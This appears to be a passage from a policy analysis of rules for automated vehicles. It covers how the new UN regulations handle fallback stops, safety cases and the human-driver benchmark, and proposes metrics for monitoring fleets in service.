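The government data contain one hint of how often automated vehicles get stuck. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Damage cannot explain the difference, since the automated vehicle was usually standing still when the other hit it. Operators tow any vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, whereas a person with a dented bumper would usually drive home.

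Average crash rates also reveal little about how a fleet handles rare scenes that people can resolve by judgement, such as a fallen power line or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street. If a fleet met such a scene once every ten million miles and caused an injury one time in ten, that would add about three crashes to a total of roughly 180 over Waymo's 271 million miles. The fleet could handle these scenes far worse than people do and still have an excellent crash rate.

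A fair comparison would require figures on how often human drivers block emergency vehicles or stop without good reason, and these studies contain none. The driver models in Regulation No. 157 don't fill the gap either, because they cover when a driver would brake for another car, but not how long a careful person would wait at a dark traffic signal or how they would make room for a fire engine. Olleja discusses a newer idea called drivership, which means driving as society expects, including not inconveniencing others through excessive caution. One way to measure it would be to record driving instructors as they demonstrate what they teach and use their behaviour as the standard. Olleja knows of nobody who has tried this.

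## Approving the fallback and monitoring it in service

An authority approving a new automated driving system (ADS) has no crash record to go by, and driver models show only how the system should brake for another car. To judge the fallback, the authority needs evidence that the vehicle will detect when it can no longer drive normally, choose a sensible place to stop, and get there using the systems that still work. The UN's new rules cover this evidence in some detail but leave most decisions about the stop to the manufacturer.

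### Two instruments under two treaties

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It adopted two closely related texts because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should start bringing all or part of the GTR into its national rules, and must give written reasons if it cannot. Carmakers therefore have no duty under the GTR until a country brings it into its national rules.

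The adopted text of Regulation No. 185 consists of the proposal WP.29/2026/137 and a list of late changes, WP.29-199-07, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some light vehicles. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at roughly one month, which fits the date of the notice better than the date of entry into force. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

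### What the manufacturer must show

Both texts depend less on test results than most vehicle rules do. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The law firm Sidley calls this a "safety assurance" approach (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

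A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the ADS can perform the whole driving task safely within its operational design domain (ODD). A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find risks, deal with them and keep checking as its software and operating areas change. Manufacturers must test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that their simulations are credible. Authorities review the management system, evaluate the safety case and may run their own tests to confirm its claims.

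Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a robotaxi that will use motorways. The part of its safety case on a failed side sensor might contain the following claims, which are illustrative and do not come from the regulation.

| Claim | Evidence an assessor could ask for | Where the claim could be weak |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the failure in time | Simulated faults, including frozen and delayed images | Faults that leave the data looking normal |
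| It chooses the least risky stop it can still reach | Simulated choices on many road layouts, with the risk estimates behind them | Map errors, such as a mislabelled lane edge |
| It can carry out the stop | Track runs with the sensor disconnected | Few speeds, curves or road surfaces tried |
| Its stops are rare and short enough | Records from road trials, and staffing plans for remote assistants | Many cars stopping at once |

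The last row concerns the company as much as the car. An assessor who examined only the vehicle would probably have missed the shortage of remote staff that kept Waymo's cars waiting during the San Francisco blackout, but one who audited the management system could have asked what the company would do if several hundred cars requested help in the same hour.

The rules also cover how the vehicle must behave. In its comments on the draft GTR, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists duties to obey traffic rules, prevent collisions, react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. The ADS must meet these duties in ordinary driving, in critical situations and after failures. It must also manage the limits of its ODD safely, moving to a mitigated risk condition (MRC) where necessary. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could therefore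 break the rules even if it hits nothing. How much disruption is unreasonable is a matter of judgement. A two-minute stop in a side street may be acceptable after a sensor fault, but not if every car in the fleet makes one each day.

In a September 2026 paper, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It asked whether to align that part of the regulation with the rest, simplify it or remove it.

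The overall standard requires the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation No. 157 offers numerical driver models for a similar comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance drafted for the new rules in July 2026 instead treats the competent driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. One manufacturer might choose a driver who responds to a hazard in 0.9 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels about eight metres further before braking. The assessor therefore has to judge the manufacturer's choice of driver before assessing whether the ADS matches that driver.

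### Features with and without a fallback user

The new rules divide automated features by whether they require a fallback user. ADSF-1 features do, as at Level 3, while ADSF-2 features, such as those in a robotaxi, do not. A vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still have a seat and controls for someone who wants to drive.

An ADSF-1 feature that is about to leave its ODD can start a "deactivation procedure", the new rules' term for handing over control. The adopted text is less clear about what the feature should do when there is no time for this. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment requiring the feature to go to an MRC if too little time remains for the transition, or if it cannot complete the procedure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they want to avoid giving control to a person who is not ready. Takeover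 experiments support the proposal. A load that falls 100 metres ahead of a car at 130 km/h is 2.8 seconds away, and even drivers given five seconds' notice braked and swerved harshly.

Another British paper suggests that the drafters consider new requirements for what features without a fallback user should do when remote help does not arrive.

### How little is fixed about the final stop

The regulation specifies when a vehicle must go to an MRC, but not how it should get there or what the end state must be. Draft guidance fills part of the gap by calling for a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights flashing, in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The risk of stopping differs greatly between these places.

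According to the guidance, the route to an MRC will vary with the situation and with what the system can do. This flexibility is necessary, since a car with a broken driveshaft cannot reach a parking space, but it also means the assessor has to find the limit in the manufacturer's own safety case. Canada has proposed that the ADS should have to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach it. This change would be useful because a car that always brakes in its lane has not selected anything, and an assessor could ask which alternatives the system had evaluated.

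The guidance explains the rules but cannot add obligations. The forum received the latest version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will therefore probably take effect about two months before its guidance is final.

### SAE's points and how the drafters settled them

SAE International commented on the draft guidance in April 2026. Its most important point concerned Annex 3 of Regulation No. 185, which requires manufacturers to report an ADS that fails to achieve an MRC when it needs one. Besides the gap for stops in unsafe places, SAE pointed out that manufacturers don't have to report a vehicle that achieves an MRC but gets into conflicts with other road users on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

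In July, the drafters removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place from the guidance and agreed to work later on cases where that place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved away. They also added an example of a failure in which the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case sets out, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its summary lists no change on conflicts during the manoeuvre.

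Suppose a robotaxi stops in a live lane just beyond a crest, sets its parking brake and waits there for 20 minutes. If its safety case names an in-lane stop as the response to that fault, the stop does not count as a failure to achieve an MRC. If a truck then hits the robotaxi and someone needs treatment, the manufacturer may have to report the crash, but not necessarily as a failure of the fallback. Bryant Walker Smith's objection to the older definition applies here too, because a manufacturer can achieve an MRC more easily if it documents a modest response. The assessor has the best chance of preventing this before approval, by asking where a sound ADS could have stopped the same vehicle on the same road.

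SAE also commented on a sentence suggesting that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the MRC than ADSF-1 features, which have a fallback user. It replied that both must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). SAE was surely right, since a robotaxi has nobody on board to correct a bad stop. Experts recommended leaving out a related explanation of how the two types would differ because they had not fully explored the matter, and the July text on end states omits it. GlobalAutoRegs records no decision on SAE's wording.

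Britain has listed open questions about how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, and what should happen after the vehicle reaches one. A new working group, due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

### Track tests and a more detailed national rule

ISO 23793-1 is narrower than the UN approach. An engineer can trigger either of its two simple stops on a track and measure the result, and another laboratory can repeat the test, which is an advantage over judging an argument. But the standard does not cover the decision to start a manoeuvre, so a car could pass every test and still fail to start a stop before driving into floodwater.

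Detailed tests are most practical when the vehicle faces few situations. For automated valet parking, the European Commission limits the speed to 30 km/h and lists scenarios that the manufacturer must adapt to its parking areas. In one, testers place the smallest road user the system can detect in eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in under nine metres. The test can cover much of what matters in valet parking, but no similar list could cover a robotaxi that drives through a whole city.

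China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, sets more detailed requirements for the stop. A Level 3 system should aim to stop at the roadside unless a severe failure makes that unsafe. It must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and should avoid obstructing traffic. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told UN colleagues that the national rule builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

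The Chinese wording gives an assessor a rule to enforce if a Level 3 car with working steering and a clear view of an empty shoulder stops in its lane. Under the UN text, the assessor would first have to show that the manufacturer should have promised more in its safety case. The Chinese rule could be too rigid where the roadside is dangerous, although the exception for severe failures partly addresses this.

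### Self-certification and the human benchmark

Under American law, manufacturers approve their own vehicles by certifying that they meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. The law requires the standards to be written in objective terms so that manufacturers can check compliance themselves.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but argued that much of the draft would not fit this system. It objected that nobody can yet measure the competent and careful driver, that a duty never to cause a collision does not allow for blocked sensors and the physics of stopping, and that the rules on simulation extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk, and wants regulators to define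 safety objectives and let companies choose how to meet them.

There is a good case for this flexibility in the fallback, because a fixed rule could require a vehicle to pull onto the shoulder in a tunnel without one, or to stop on a railway crossing. The Alliance also questions whether a vehicle that needs a tow has necessarily had a serious crash, since slight sensor damage can disable an automated car. Jang's towing figures support the Alliance on this point.

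The Alliance's objection to the collision rule is less convincing about what the vehicle should do afterwards. The draft would have the vehicle remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance points out that such a person may be far away in parts of the United States. That is a fair reason to let a remote assistant confirm that the car can move, but not to let the car decide alone, given the Cruise dragging.

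Consumer Reports makes the same criticism of the human benchmark but draws a different conclusion. It calls the comparison foundational as a concept but insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and NHTSA can check. It also wants independent experts or the agency to examine safety cases, so they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The industry's alternative would not solve the measurement problem, because "unreasonable risk" needs a threshold just as "competent" does. Consumer Reports notes that NHTSA mostly decides what risk is unreasonable through its powers over defects, after the vehicles are on the road.

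Without outside review, a company could choose the human driver its system is compared with, define what counts as an acceptable stop, and then certify that it had met both standards. European-style approval at least requires someone outside the company to review its safety argument before the vehicle goes on the road, though the reviewer needs the skill to challenge that argument.

NHTSA is revising voluntary guidance for now. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and possible chapters cover safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash.

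### A checklist for vehicles in service

Approval rests partly on predictions, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles on the road. Manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on serious ones and report periodically on broader trends. Each vehicle must also store safety data. Recommendations summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV session 17* would have the vehicle log the time of each ODD exit and fallback response.

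Experience with such monitoring is limited. In April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment as still conceptual, though it was presenting a project meant to change that. The European Commission has tested possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator could use following distance to find risky driving, but not to judge whether a stopped car is waiting in a good place.

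Four simple measures would describe the fallback better: how often it is needed, how often it reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC), how often it does so outside live lanes, and how long cars that stop in a live lane stay there. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres in a year and needs its fallback 200 times. The fallback reaches an MRC 196 times, 147 of them outside live lanes. Of the 49 cars that stop in a live lane, 45 are gone after five minutes and the other four after 90 minutes.

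| Measure | Result (invented) | Do the UN rules require it? | How a company could improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres per million km | 20 | Not clearly; reporting after an MRC is among Britain's open questions | Drive on when in doubt, or add easy kilometres |
| Share of MRCs outside live lanes | 75% | Not clearly; by SAE's reading, an unsafe location needs no report | Add needless roadside stops, or make risky lane changes |
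| Time to clear a live lane | Median 5 minutes, mean 12 | Not clearly; duties after an MRC are also on Britain's list | Start the clock late, or move cars before checking around them |
| Failures to reach an MRC | 4, or 2% | Yes, when an MRC was necessary | Document a less demanding response in the safety case |

A low number of manoeuvres can mean that a car is reliable or that it fails to detect problems. The Waymo car that slowed for floodwater and then drove in would not have added to this count. A company could also label a stop as a wait for remote assistance, as happened at San Francisco's dark junctions, and leave it out of the count. The rate also depends on where the fleet drives. If the fleet added 10 million kilometres on quiet motorways with only 50 manoeuvres, its rate would fall from 20 to 12.5 per million kilometres, even though its city cars stopped as often as before. Regulators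 would need separate figures for each type of road and a count of every unplanned stop, whatever the company calls it.

The share of stops outside live lanes is just as easy to distort. If the fleet made another 200 kerbside stops for trivial faults, the share would rise from 75% to 88%, even though 49 cars would still have stopped in live lanes. A company that published only the median time to clear could report five minutes and omit the four cars that blocked a lane for an hour and a half.

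Total time spent in live lanes is harder to manipulate. The 49 cars stood there for 585 minutes, or 58.5 minutes per million kilometres, and extra kerbside stops would not change that figure. The four long stops account for 360 of those minutes, so the company would gain most by preventing or shortening such stops. It could still lower the rate by adding easy kilometres or moving cars off unsafely. A regulator should therefore also see the results by road type and any collisions while cars were moving off.

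Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA for some of the necessary data. It wants crash reports to show the distance driven and whether the ADS had left its ODD, suffered a relevant failure, asked a person to intervene, started a move to an MRC or used remote help. These reports would still be filed only after a crash or another reportable incident. To calculate how long vehicles spend stopped in live lanes, a regulator would also need records of stops that led to no injury or damage.
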